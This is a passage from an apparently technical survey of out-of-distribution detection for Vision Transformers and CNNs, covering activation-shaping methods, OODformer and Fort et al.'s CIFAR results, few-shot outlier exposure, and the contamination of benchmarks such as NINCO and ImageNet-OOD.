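This cannot be the whole explanation, because ASH-P has no scaling factor and still reached an AUROC of only 22.3% in Guglielmo and Masana's test on a ViT-B/16, although they list it as applicable to Transformers. ASH-S did about the same (22.7%), while SCALE, which scales without pruning, got 68.6% and plain energy got 72.4%. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the pruning. After a ReLU, the smallest activations are zero or close to it, and the classifier barely uses them. Among signed activations, the smallest are the most *negative*, and these can matter a great deal, because a strongly negative activation times a negative weight is evidence for a class. ASH deletes all such evidence. An AUROC of 22% also means that the ranking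 is mostly upside down, so reversing the score would give 78%, but nobody could know to do this without OOD images to test on.

The results for ReAct and DICE are less settled. On the ViT-B/16 of Guglielmo and Masana, energy had an FPR95 of 88.5%, which ReAct lowered to 66.2% and DICE to 65.2%. DICE therefore greatly improved detection on this ViT-B/16 but made it much worse on another. Guglielmo and Masana's comparison is generous, because it reports each method at its best setting, tuned on OOD images. Energy also did so poorly on this model that it left plenty of room for improvement. The gains from ReAct and DICE on a ResNet-50 are no guide to how they will do on a particular ViT, but it would be too broad to conclude that they do not work on ViTs.

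One response is to leave the features unedited. Djurisic, the lead developer of ASH, later took this approach with Liu and Nikolic. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) notes that many detectors have difficulty maintaining their performance on a new architecture, and proposes rescaling the logits instead.

### What Ranked Activation Shift changes

Guglielmo and Masana also edit the features, but their method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), works for both positive and negative activations. RAS first sorts each training image's activations from largest to smallest and averages the sorted lists. This gives a reference profile with an average value for each rank, from the largest activation to the 768th. For a new image, RAS replaces each activation with the profile value of the same rank. The edited vector then goes through the last layer, and the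 detector computes the energy score as usual.

With a profile of (3, 1, −1, −3), for example, the features (5, −4, 0, 2) become (3, −3, −1, 1). The channels keep their ranking, but their values are now those of an average training image. Every image then has the same set of activations, and so the same sum and length, which means the score depends only on which channels are high and which are low. The method has no threshold to tune and no ratio that can turn negative.

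On the ViT-B/16 above, RAS raised the AUROC from 72.4% to 81.5% and cut the FPR95 from 88.5% to 55.2%, without changing the classification accuracy of 81.1%. A small number of unlabeled ID images is enough to build a useful profile. In a timing test on a small ResNet, sorting made the detector 6% slower than plain energy. AdaSCALE, a version of SCALE that adjusts its percentile to each image, performed about as well as RAS on this ViT, with a slightly better AUROC (82.4%) and a slightly worse FPR95 (56.7%), but it needs an extra backward pass for every image.

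RAS reduces the overlap between ID and OOD scores by making the scores less scattered, not by pushing them further apart. On a ResNet-50, the standard deviation of the ID energy scores fell from 4.4 to 3.1, while the gap between the average ID and OOD scores narrowed from 4.9 to 4.4. RAS is not always the best choice. On the same ResNet-50, where the activations are non-negative, SCALE had an AUROC of 90.4% and RAS 86.6%.

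The gain on the ViT also looks smaller next to the results of Müller and Hein, who used the same five OOD datasets. Their Augreg ViT-B/16 has the same architecture but different trained weights, and it reached an FPR95 of 33.7% using the energy score with unedited activations. Changing the weights lowered FPR95 more than the best method of editing the activations did.

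## What did the first ViT and DeiT detectors achieve?

Two research groups published OOD detectors built on Vision Transformers in 2021. Koner and colleagues presented OODformer at the British Machine Vision Conference that November, and Fort and colleagues published their study at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Both groups took a Transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned all its weights on a small dataset. They then applied MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, scores that were already several years old, so the gains came from the network that supplied the features.

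### The CIFAR near-OOD test

Both groups concentrated on telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart. Each dataset has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and the two share no classes. In the test, a classifier trained on either dataset has to reject images from the other. *OpenOOD* (2022) later used CIFAR-10 as one of its two near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100.

The test is harder when CIFAR-100 is the training set. Among the earlier results that Koner and colleagues collected, the best AUROC was 93.4% with CIFAR-10 as the training set and 78.3% with CIFAR-100. When trained on CIFAR-100, the original Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 94.5% against images of house numbers but only 55.3% against CIFAR-10, which is close to guessing.

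Fort and colleagues and OODformer both reached about 96% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, but they compared their results with different earlier models. Fort and colleagues show a gain of 11 points over the previous record of about 85%, set by a 2020 model from Hongjie Zhang and colleagues. OODformer leaves that model out of its comparison and shows a gain of 18 points.

### How OODformer works

OODformer's standard network is a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Koner and colleagues replaced its classification layer and fine-tuned the network on the ID dataset with ordinary cross-entropy. They used stochastic gradient descent for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), with a batch size of 256, a learning rate of 0.01 that rose and fell in cycles, and a weight decay of 0.0005. The input size was 224 by 224 pixels, so they had to enlarge CIFAR images sevenfold in each direction.

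The detector then works as follows:

1. Run all training images through the fine-tuned network and keep the final class token of each, after layer normalisation.
2. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and the covariance Σ_c of its class tokens.
3. For a new image, compute the Mahalanobis distance from its class token to every class mean, and keep the smallest.
4. Take the highest softmax probability for the same image.
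5. Call the image an outlier if the distance is above one threshold *or* the probability is below another.

With D_c for the distance to class c, the decision rule is

$$\text{outlier if}\quad \min_c D_c(h) > t_{\text{distance}} \quad\text{or}\quad \max_c p_c < t_{\text{conf}}$$

Rejecting an image when either score fails its threshold makes the detector stricter than using one score alone. If each threshold rejects 5% of ID images, the two together reject between 5% and 10%. But the published AUROC figures are for the distance and the softmax probability separately, so they do not describe the combined rule.

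Step 2 also differs from the Mahalanobis detector in the previous section by using a separate covariance matrix for each class instead of one for all classes. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so each 768 × 768 covariance matrix has rank 499 at most and no inverse. An implementation has to regularise the matrix, use a pseudoinverse or go back to a shared covariance, and the printed algorithm includes none of these steps.

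Layer normalisation standardises the numbers within each image's vector, but it does not guarantee that the vectors of different images are normally distributed. Koner and colleagues assume that it does when they justify using the Mahalanobis distance, so their justification fails. In practice the choice of distance made little difference. Cosine distance did almost as well as Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance somewhat worse, and the results varied by about two points either way.

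### OODformer's results

With the distance score, OODformer reached an AUROC of 98.6% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 96.1% for the reverse. The table shows some of its results. LSUN is a set of scene images, and ImageNet-30 consists of 30 ImageNet classes.

| Training set (ID) | OOD set | AUROC, distance | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.2 | 97.6 |
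| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 94.6 | 86.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, resized | 92.5 | 86.1 |
| ImageNet-30 | Places365 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| ImageNet-30 | Stanford Dogs | 99.9 | 99.0 |

The distance score beat softmax on all twelve dataset pairs in the study, by one to three points for most pairs but by six to eight when CIFAR-100 was the training set.

CIFAR-10 was easier for the CIFAR-100 model to reject than LSUN or the resized ImageNet images, although CIFAR-10 is supposed to be the near-OOD set. Fort and colleagues found something similar, with an AUROC of 96.2% against CIFAR-10 and 94.0% against the scenes of Places365. Similarity between class names is evidently a poor predictor of which images these models confuse.

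The ImageNet-30 results are weaker evidence than they look because the network was pretrained to recognise ImageNet's classes, including the 30 "training" classes and the dogs.

Koner and colleagues also compared four sizes of Transformer on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 5 | ImageNet-1k | 95.4 | 94.4 |
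| DeiT-Small | 22 | ImageNet-1k | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| ViT-Base | 86.5 | ImageNet-21k | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| ViT-Large | 307 | ImageNet-21k | 98.8 | 99.1 |

They conclude that Transformers keep improving as detectors when they get larger, whereas ResNets level off (their pretrained ResNets all stayed near 90%). However, the series doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the pretraining data switches to ImageNet-21k between DeiT-Small and ViT-Base. Each step multiplies the number of parameters by about four. The share of wrongly ordered pairs, which is 100% minus the AUROC, falls by 39% from DeiT-Tiny to DeiT-Small, 59% from DeiT-Small to ViT-Base, and 36% from ViT-Base to ViT-Large. Size probably helps, since AUROC rises within each family, but the largest relative improvement coincides with the change in pretraining data.

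### The one-class experiment

Koner and colleagues also trained on only one CIFAR-10 class, treating it as normal and the other nine as anomalies. They repeated this for all ten classes, and the average AUROC was 95.7%, compared with 94.3% for CSI, an earlier method that learns by contrasting altered copies of images.

OODformer scored higher than CSI on eight of the ten classes and slightly lower on automobiles and dogs. Cats account for about half of its average lead, with an AUROC of 93.1% for OODformer and 86.4% for CSI. On several other classes, the two methods were within half a point.

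It is unclear what the network could have learned from this training. Cross-entropy is the only loss the paper describes. With a single class, the softmax has one output, which is always 1, so the loss is zero for every image and the network learns nothing. With ten outputs, the network could minimize the loss by predicting the same class for every image. If Koner and colleagues used this loss, the 95.7% mostly measures how well the pretrained features already group images of one kind. That would be an interesting result, but it would be little evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

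### Does attention explain the results?

Koner and colleagues attribute OODformer's success to global self-attention. In their account, an object is a collection of attributes in different parts of the image, each represented by one or more patches. Attention relates these attributes across the whole image, and the class token gathers the result. An OOD object has missing, altered or unfamiliar attributes, so its class token ends up far from every class mean. A convolutional network builds its features from local neighbourhoods, so it should be worse at this.

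After the sevenfold enlargement of CIFAR images, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers about 2.3 by 2.3 pixels of the original photograph. That is too small to show much of an attribute such as a wheel or an ear, so any such attribute must come from a combination of patches.

The direct evidence is a set of attention maps for two images, taken from the last layer of a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. One image shows a truck, which is a known class, and the other shows a mountain, which is not. The class token attended mostly to the vehicle in the truck image and to the sky and water in the mountain image. In both images, the maps for individual patches highlighted regions of similar colour or texture. Koner and colleagues conclude that the mountain got a low similarity score because attention was misplaced and the image lacked known attributes.

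The maps show where the class token attended in one layer for these two images, but they cannot show that attention caused the low score. By the last layer, every patch token has exchanged information with every other token eleven times, so the token at the position of the sky may carry information about the mountain. An attention weight also measures only how much of a token's value vector enters the average, not what that vector contains or how it moves the class token relative to the class means.

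The mountain example could also support the opposite prediction, that the detector would miss the outlier. CIFAR-10 contains ships and airplanes, which people usually photograph against water and sky. A class token that attends to this background might well move *towards* a known class, and Koner and colleagues themselves attribute the wrong class label to background similarity.

Establishing a cause would take an intervention, which the study does not include. One could block attention to the patches that show the truck and check whether the truck's distance score rises, or train the same network with attention restricted to nearby patches and see whether the AUROC falls. Either test would need many images, preferably near-OOD ones such as pickup trucks, since a mountain looks nothing like any CIFAR-10 class. Experiments by Fort and colleagues also provide some evidence against a special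 role for attention, because MLP-Mixer, which has no self-attention, came within 0.3 points of ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

The fine-tuned ViT placed ID images closer to their class means than the ResNet did, and OOD images farther away. This separation makes the detector work, but the comparison doesn't show whether it came from the architecture, the pretraining or the fine-tuning.

### Fort and colleagues: full fine-tuning of a large pretrained ViT

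Fort and colleagues used the standard ViT-B/16 and R50+ViT-B/16, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The second network feeds the output of a ResNet-50 into the Transformer instead of raw patches. They fine-tuned every weight on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then computed MSP and the Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix. Unlike Koner and colleagues, they used no data augmentation during fine-tuning, because they found the features were better without it.

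| Training set (ID) | OOD set | Model | Accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 90.95 | 95.53 | 91.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | R50+ViT-B/16 | 91.71 | 96.23 | 92.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 98.10 | 98.42 | 97.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | R50+ViT-B/16 | 98.70 | 98.52 | 97.75 |

Even plain MSP, at 92%, beat the earlier record for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. With a Mahalanobis score, the ViT-B/16 results are also close to OODformer's, differing by 0.2 points in one direction and 0.6 in the other despite different fine-tuning recipes. The MSP results for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 differ more (91.9% and 88.9%), so MSP may depend more on the recipe.

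Fine-tuning contributed a lot to these figures. It raised the Mahalanobis AUROC of a ViT-B/16 by 27 points in the experiment by Ren and colleagues described in the previous section. A two-dimensional projection by Fort and colleagues suggests why. The pretrained ViT already separated two CIFAR-100 classes, sunflowers and turtles, but did not give automobiles from CIFAR-10 clearly higher outlier scores. After fine-tuning, the known classes formed tight clusters and the automobiles lay well outside them.

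Training only the last layer gives weaker detectors. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained DeiT-Small this way and obtained MSP AUROCs of 90.7% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 75.7% for the reverse. The fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16 reached 97.7% and 91.9% with the same score. DeiT-Small is smaller and was pretrained on less data, so fine-tuning explains only part of the difference.

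Newer networks can do well on this test without fine-tuning. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) used DINOv3-L, a large ViT pretrained without labels, and left its weights unchanged. A small diffusion model, fitted to the features of unlabelled ID images, scored new images. The AUROC was 94.3% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and 96.9% for the reverse. On a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, the same method reached only 85.5% and 91.0% against two near-OOD sets, so success on CIFAR does not fully carry over to larger photographs.

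Researchers can build harder tests than the CIFAR pair from the same classes. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) used images designed to lie closer to the known classes, which lowered the AUPRC of a ViT-B/16 by 7 to 26 points, depending on the score used. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) showed that small, deliberate pixel changes can make even the best of these ViT detectors classify a CIFAR-10 image as in-distribution.

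### Did the detector match a person?

Fort and colleagues also took the test themselves. A program showed 20 random images at a time from both test sets, and the person clicked on every image from one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Three sessions in April 2021 covered 3,780 images and gave an average AUROC of 95.9%. Fort and colleagues call this an approximate estimate and do not claim it is the best a person can do.

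The detector also scored 96%, but this does not show that it had reached human level, because the two scores measure different things. A click is a yes-or-no answer, and the AUROC of yes-or-no answers is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images that the person clicked on and the share of CIFAR-100 images that the person left alone. By this measure, the person was right about 96% of the time. The detector's 96% is the share of image pairs that it put in the right order, which is easier.

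A fairer comparison uses a fixed threshold. Fort and colleagues report that when the CIFAR-100 detector caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it wrongly rejected 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 images. They count OOD as the positive class, so this is not the FPR95 used elsewhere in this report. The detector was therefore right on 95% of the CIFAR-10 images and 81.3% of the CIFAR-100 images, an average of about 88%.

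The person's task was also easier than this detector's, with ten classes to remember instead of 100. The detector fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had the same ten classes, and it wrongly rejected 6.9% of ID images at the corresponding threshold, for an average of 94%. Other thresholds might give slightly better averages. The detectors were therefore close to the person's accuracy with ten classes, but probably well short of it with 100.

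Some errors came from the test data. The CIFAR-10 images that the CIFAR-100 detector scored as most in-distribution included a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". Foxes and kangaroos are CIFAR-100 classes, so accepting these images was correct. Some classes also overlap, since CIFAR-10's "automobile" class and CIFAR-100's "bus" class both include many vans. A detector would have to reproduce these labelling inconsistencies to get a perfect score.

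### Few-shot outlier exposure

Both detectors described so far learn only from ID images. *Outlier exposure*, an older technique, also trains the classifier on a large collection of known outliers, usually by teaching it to spread its probability evenly over the classes for these outliers. Fort and colleagues asked how much only a few outliers would help. They had in mind teams that are willing to collect some examples by hand, or that regularly retrain a system and can add each outlier they discover.

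Their method treats the outliers as extra classes. Suppose that there are K known classes and O outlier classes. The fine-tuned ViT stays fixed, and a new linear layer learns to sort its features into K + O classes. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, this means 100 + 10 = 110 outputs. The score of a new image is the total probability of the known classes:

$$S_{\text{OE}}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c$$

If an image of a car gets a probability of 0.7 for the outlier class "automobile", 0.2 for the known class "bus" and 0.1 for the known class "pickup truck", its score is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Unlike an ordinary softmax classifier, this one can assign probability outside the known classes, as long as the image resembles an outlier it was trained on.

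With one image per outlier class, the training set has 50,000 ID images and only ten outliers, and the new layer could almost ignore the outliers. Fort and colleagues therefore repeat each outlier by a factor of

$$\Gamma = \frac{|D_{\text{in}}|}{|D_{\text{out}}|} \cdot \frac{O}{K} = \frac{50{,}000}{10} \cdot \frac{10}{100} = 500$$

Each outlier class then contributes 500 examples, the same number as each CIFAR-100 class, although all 500 are copies of one picture.

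The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 with R50+ViT-B/16. The row for zero images is the Mahalanobis result from above.

| Images per outlier class | Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 | With fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 96.23 |
| 1 | 88.73 | 98.70 |
| 2 | 92.94 | 99.02 |
| 3 | 93.25 | 99.16 |
| 10 | 95.73 | 99.46 |
| 100 | 97.70 | 99.67 |

Ten outlier images, one per class, removed about two thirds of the remaining ordering errors. Without fine-tuning, the detector was worse with a hundred outliers (ten per class) than the fine-tuned detector was with none. In the reverse direction, the fine-tuned model reached 98.96% with one image per class and 99.29% with ten. Fort and colleagues also merged all the outliers into a single extra class. This made little difference after fine-tuning but more without it, presumably because the fine-tuned features already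 form tight clusters.

Even the names of the outlier classes can improve detection. Fort and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs that can measure how well an image fits a piece of text. With only the CIFAR-100 class names, CLIP's AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images as outliers was 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 class names as alternatives raised it to 94.7%, with no training on either dataset.

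These gains depend on knowing what the outliers will be. The example images come from the same dataset and the same ten classes as the OOD test images. The 99.46% therefore measures how well the model recognises ten kinds of outlier it has already been shown, which is closer to ordinary classification than to detecting something new.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of this kind of gain remains when the training outliers come from different datasets than the test outliers. They fitted a linear detector on half the images of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half, then repeated the test with a detector fitted on several other OOD datasets. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC dropped from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% of a score that uses no outliers. For 11 ImageNet classifiers, including ViT-B/16 and DeiT III, it dropped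 from 98.9% to 91.7%, still slightly above the 89.1% without outliers. Their detectors are not few-shot and do not use the K + O classifier, so the drop may differ in size for the fine-tuned ViT.

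## How is detection measured, and can the test sets be trusted?

Results on the small CIFAR datasets do not reliably predict results on larger ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* compared the same post-hoc scores on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, KNN had the best near-OOD AUROC (90.6%), while ASH (75.3%) was far below MSP (88.0%). With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, ASH was best (78.2%) and KNN (71.1%) was below MSP (76.0%).

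ImageNet-1k has since become the default ID dataset, according to *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a large set of industrial images. This made clean test sets harder to build. Outliers are easy to find for CIFAR-10 because it has only ten classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include plates, poles, hay and lakeshores, so it is hard to find a photograph that contains none of them.

### How OpenOOD v1.5 arranges its sets

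For ImageNet-1k classifiers, OpenOOD v1.5 uses 45,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as ID data and five other datasets as OOD data. The first two OOD sets below are near-OOD, and the other three are far-OOD.

- **SSB-hard** has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21k classes. Its designers chose classes by their distance from the known ones in WordNet, the database of English word meanings that supplies ImageNet's classes.
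- **NINCO** has 5,879 images in 64 classes, which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked by hand.
- **iNaturalist** has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species.
- **Textures** has 5,640 images of objects with one of 47 patterns, such as stripes.
- **OpenImage-O** has 17,632 varied photographs from the Open Images collection.

The remaining 5,000 ImageNet images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O are for tuning. Some earlier researchers tuned their detectors on the test images, which made the results look too good.

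The headline near-OOD AUROC is the average over two test sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and the headline far-OOD AUROC is the average over three, including Textures and iNaturalist. Each set has equal weight within its average.

For CIFAR, test sets are split into near-OOD and far-OOD by the content of their images. Splitting by content was too ambiguous for ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 varied classes, so the benchmark's designers looked at how well existing detectors did on each set and called the harder sets near-OOD. "Near-OOD" on ImageNet-1k therefore means "hard for the detectors of 2023" for any reason, and a set can be hard because many of its images are not outliers.

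### Known objects among the outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the common test sets and looked for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They left unclear cases out of the count.

| Test set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| C-OOD benchmark | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 32.1% |
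| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With 400 images, the larger percentages have a margin of error of about five points, which is far too small to make Places or SSB-hard trustworthy.

Some of this contamination is *categorical*, meaning that a class in the test set is the same as a known class or part of one. Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1k has "hay". Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, has a large group of fungi that mostly fall under the ImageNet class "mushroom". The rest is *incidental*, meaning that a known object appears in a picture of something else. Pictures of table knives often include a plate, and the "striped" images in Textures often show a zebra. Wang and colleagues had already removed four textures that duplicate ImageNet classes, but about 20% of the images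 in their version of Textures still contained a known object.

Comparing class names cannot reliably keep known objects out of a test set, even when both sets of names come from WordNet. "Police dog" is neither above nor below "German shepherd" in the WordNet hierarchy, yet most pictures of police dogs show German shepherds. An automatic filter would need a classifier that reliably spots known objects in difficult pictures, which would already solve much of the problem the test set is meant to pose. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a person has to look at the images.

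### How contamination penalises the better model

One of the contaminated images shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and ImageNet-1k has a class for poles. A ViT classifies the image as a pole with an MSP above its threshold of 38%, so its detector accepts the image. A ResNet-50 gives no class a high probability, so its detector rejects the image. The benchmark labels the image an outlier, so it counts the ViT's correct answer as a false positive and the ResNet-50's failure to detect the pole as a success. The same happens with the oranges behind the flying fox.

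The size of the effect follows from a short formula. Let p be the share of test images with a known object, a the share of these that the detector accepts, and f its false positive rate on the genuine outliers. The benchmark then measures

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

A perfect detector would have f = 0, and at the usual threshold it would accept 95% of the images with known objects. So its measured FPR95 would be 0.95p, which is 40% on SSB-hard and 57% on Places.

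Some real detectors score better than that. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) combined EVA02-L, a large and accurate Transformer, with 21 post-hoc scores. The best FPR95 was 33.1% on SSB-hard and 25.3% on Places. To reach these figures, the detectors must reject many images that contain a known object. On Places, if every accepted image contained one, the detector accepted 25.3/59.5, or 43%, of such images, and otherwise it accepted fewer. It accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Known objects in these sets are often small or in the background, so missing them is understandable. But missing them lowers the FPR95, so choosing the best of 21 scores on such a set favours the ones that miss the most.

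Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the distortion by removing the contaminated images and retesting a ViT. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The contaminated images had made the Mahalanobis detector's lead look smaller than it was. For one strong detector, over 85% of the Species images counted as false positives contained a known object.

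### How NINCO was built

NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". Bitterwolf and colleagues started with classes from existing datasets that seemed to be absent from ImageNet-1k. Of the final 64 classes, 35 come from Species, seven from a set of food photographs, four from a general object collection, four from a set of nursing-home furnishings, three from Places and one from ImageNet-21k. They collected the other ten from iNaturalist, Flickr and similar websites.

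They first checked each class against WordNet definitions, the taxonomy on iNaturalist and Wikipedia. An ImageNet class can have several keywords, and they excluded anything that fits even one of them. For example, the orangutan class has the keywords "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The second refers only to the Bornean species, but a Sumatran orangutan fits the first, so it cannot be an outlier. The northern elephant seal is a valid outlier because it doesn't fit any keyword for the sea lion class, partly because it has no visible ears.

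Then they looked at every image and removed it if a known object was even partly visible, if they could not decide, or if the new object was missing, as in many wildlife photographs of tracks and remains. They did this themselves instead of paying crowd workers, so that people who knew the class definitions judged the doubtful cases.

People cannot keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the screen showed a ViT's five most likely classes beside each image. This probably made the cleaning more thorough, but the people checking the images were more likely to find an object from a known class if the ViT recognised it than if only another network did. That difference may slightly favour ViTs in later tests.

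Bitterwolf and colleagues also released the 2,715 genuine outliers from the 400-image samples as a second clean test set. With EVA02-L, the best FPR95 on this set is 12.2%, while the average on the 11 full sets is 22.6%, even with the best score chosen separately for each. The two figures weight the sets differently, but contamination plausibly explains a good part of the gap.

### One result per class

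A single average over outliers is meaningful only if we know how often each kind will turn up. Nobody knows this, and NINCO's mix of fish, cacti and desserts doesn't match what a deployed camera would see. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore compute FPR95 separately for each of the 64 classes and recommend publishing all the values. Their summary figure is the mean over classes, which gives the 31 pictures of horse hoof clams the same weight as the 176 of two-toed amphiumas (a kind of salamander).

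The best combination in their study was the Mahalanobis distance on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with a mean FPR95 of 27.5%. The table shows that the FPR95 for individual classes can be far from this mean.

| NINCO class | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Cat-faced spider | 90 | 96 | 91 |
| Donut | 81 | 80 | 84 |
| High heels | 47 | 32 | 80 |
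| Chicken quesadilla | 86 | 97 | 73 |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 67 | 49 | 69 |
| Windsor chair | 97 | 25 | 16 |
| French fries | 38 | 39 | 3 |
| California pitcher plant | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| **Mean of all 64 classes** | **51.9** | **36.9** | **27.5** |

With the Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 is 5% or lower on about a third of the classes and above 50% on 17. Most of the worst failures are on classes with an obvious counterpart in ImageNet-1k. The classifier mistakes the fur seal for a sea lion, the cat-faced spider for a barn spider, the donut for a bagel and the quesadilla for a burrito.

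The fur seal photographs are a fair test because they contain enough information to tell the animals from sea lions, even though few people could do so. A ViT trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger label set that includes a fur seal class, classifies 92% of them correctly and only 6% as sea lions. Most people could tell donuts from bagels without help.

A detector can also have a better mean and still do worse on some classes. For high heels, the Mahalanobis distance accepts 80% of the images as in-distribution, far more than MSP or energy does. A shoe shop and a botanical garden should therefore choose different scores for the same ViT, which the mean would not show.

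### The unit tests

NINCO contains only photographs, but a camera can also fail or have something in front of its lens. Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests", a term from software engineering for small checks that a working program should always pass. Each consists of 400 synthetic images in the sizes and file formats of typical ImageNet photographs:

- five kinds of plain or striped colour areas with random colours: one colour, three broad stripes (two versions), horizontal stripes and vertical stripes;
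- all black, all white and random shades of grey;
- three kinds of pixel noise (uniform, Gaussian, and each colour channel fully on or off);
- ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled, both sharp and blurred;
- four kinds of smooth or blotchy colour patterns made by blurring noise.

A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%, and a good detector should pass every test. The 10% limit is a suggestion, and users can change it. The NINCO mean excludes these results because an FPR95 of 20% on plain colours would be a serious fault but would barely change an average over photographs.

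The table gives FPR95 for three of the tests. "Cosine" is the cosine similarity between an image's features and the nearest class mean.

| Model (pretrained on ImageNet-21k) | Score | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 |
| ViT-B/16 | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
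| ConvNeXt-B | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values for the black and the white images are all 0% or 100% because the 400 black images are practically identical after resizing, so the detector accepts all of them or none. With ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis detector accepts every black image as in-distribution, so it would fail to flag the black frames from a broken camera.

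Such failures are common. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers in the study, while the cosine score did so on only seven. With the Mahalanobis distance, the ViT-B/16 in the table passed all 17 tests, but DeiT III-B, trained only on ImageNet-1k, failed 14 at 384 pixels and 16 at 224 pixels. It failed the black, white and grey tests at both resolutions.

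The failures matter, even though one line of code could catch a black frame, because they show that a score can be low for unfamiliar animals and high for an image with no content. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good detection either. KNN on the ViT-B/16 failed none of them, but its mean FPR95 on NINCO was 62.7%, worse than MSP's.

### ImageNet-OOD: choosing classes first

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, agree that contaminated test sets are a problem, but they criticise NINCO for a different reason. Its images come from different sources than ImageNet's, so they may differ in style as well as content. A detector could respond to this hidden covariate shift and be credited with recognising new classes. Yang and colleagues give the example of an ostrich photograph that they zoomed in on slightly. A ResNet-50 still classified it correctly with 98% confidence, but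 the share of ImageNet-OOD images that ViM ranked as less familiar than the photograph fell from 99% to 62%.

They therefore took all their outliers from ImageNet-21k, which shares its collection process with ImageNet-1k, and narrowed down the classes step by step:

1. Remove the known classes and every class above or below them in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" has to go because it includes ice cream.
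2. Remove all living things, because WordNet's hierarchy is unreliable there. Pictures of herbivores include cattle, but WordNet does not list cattle under "herbivore".
3. Remove classes that a broader reading of the known ones would cover. A classifier for dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is then arguably a known thing in a new form.
4. Look at sample images and keep only classes that a person can tell from the known ones. Violas go because they look like violins, and aqualungs because nearly every picture shows a scuba diver. This took 20 hours and left 637 classes.
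5. Spend six more hours removing individual images with wrong labels.

ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images, over five times as many as NINCO, in ten times as many classes. But if a single reviewer checked them all in six hours, each image got about two thirds of a second. That is enough time to notice a wrong main subject but hardly enough to find a known object in the background, so ImageNet-OOD probably has more incidental contamination than NINCO. It also has no animals or plants, which make up most of NINCO and include its two hardest classes, so the two sets complement each other.

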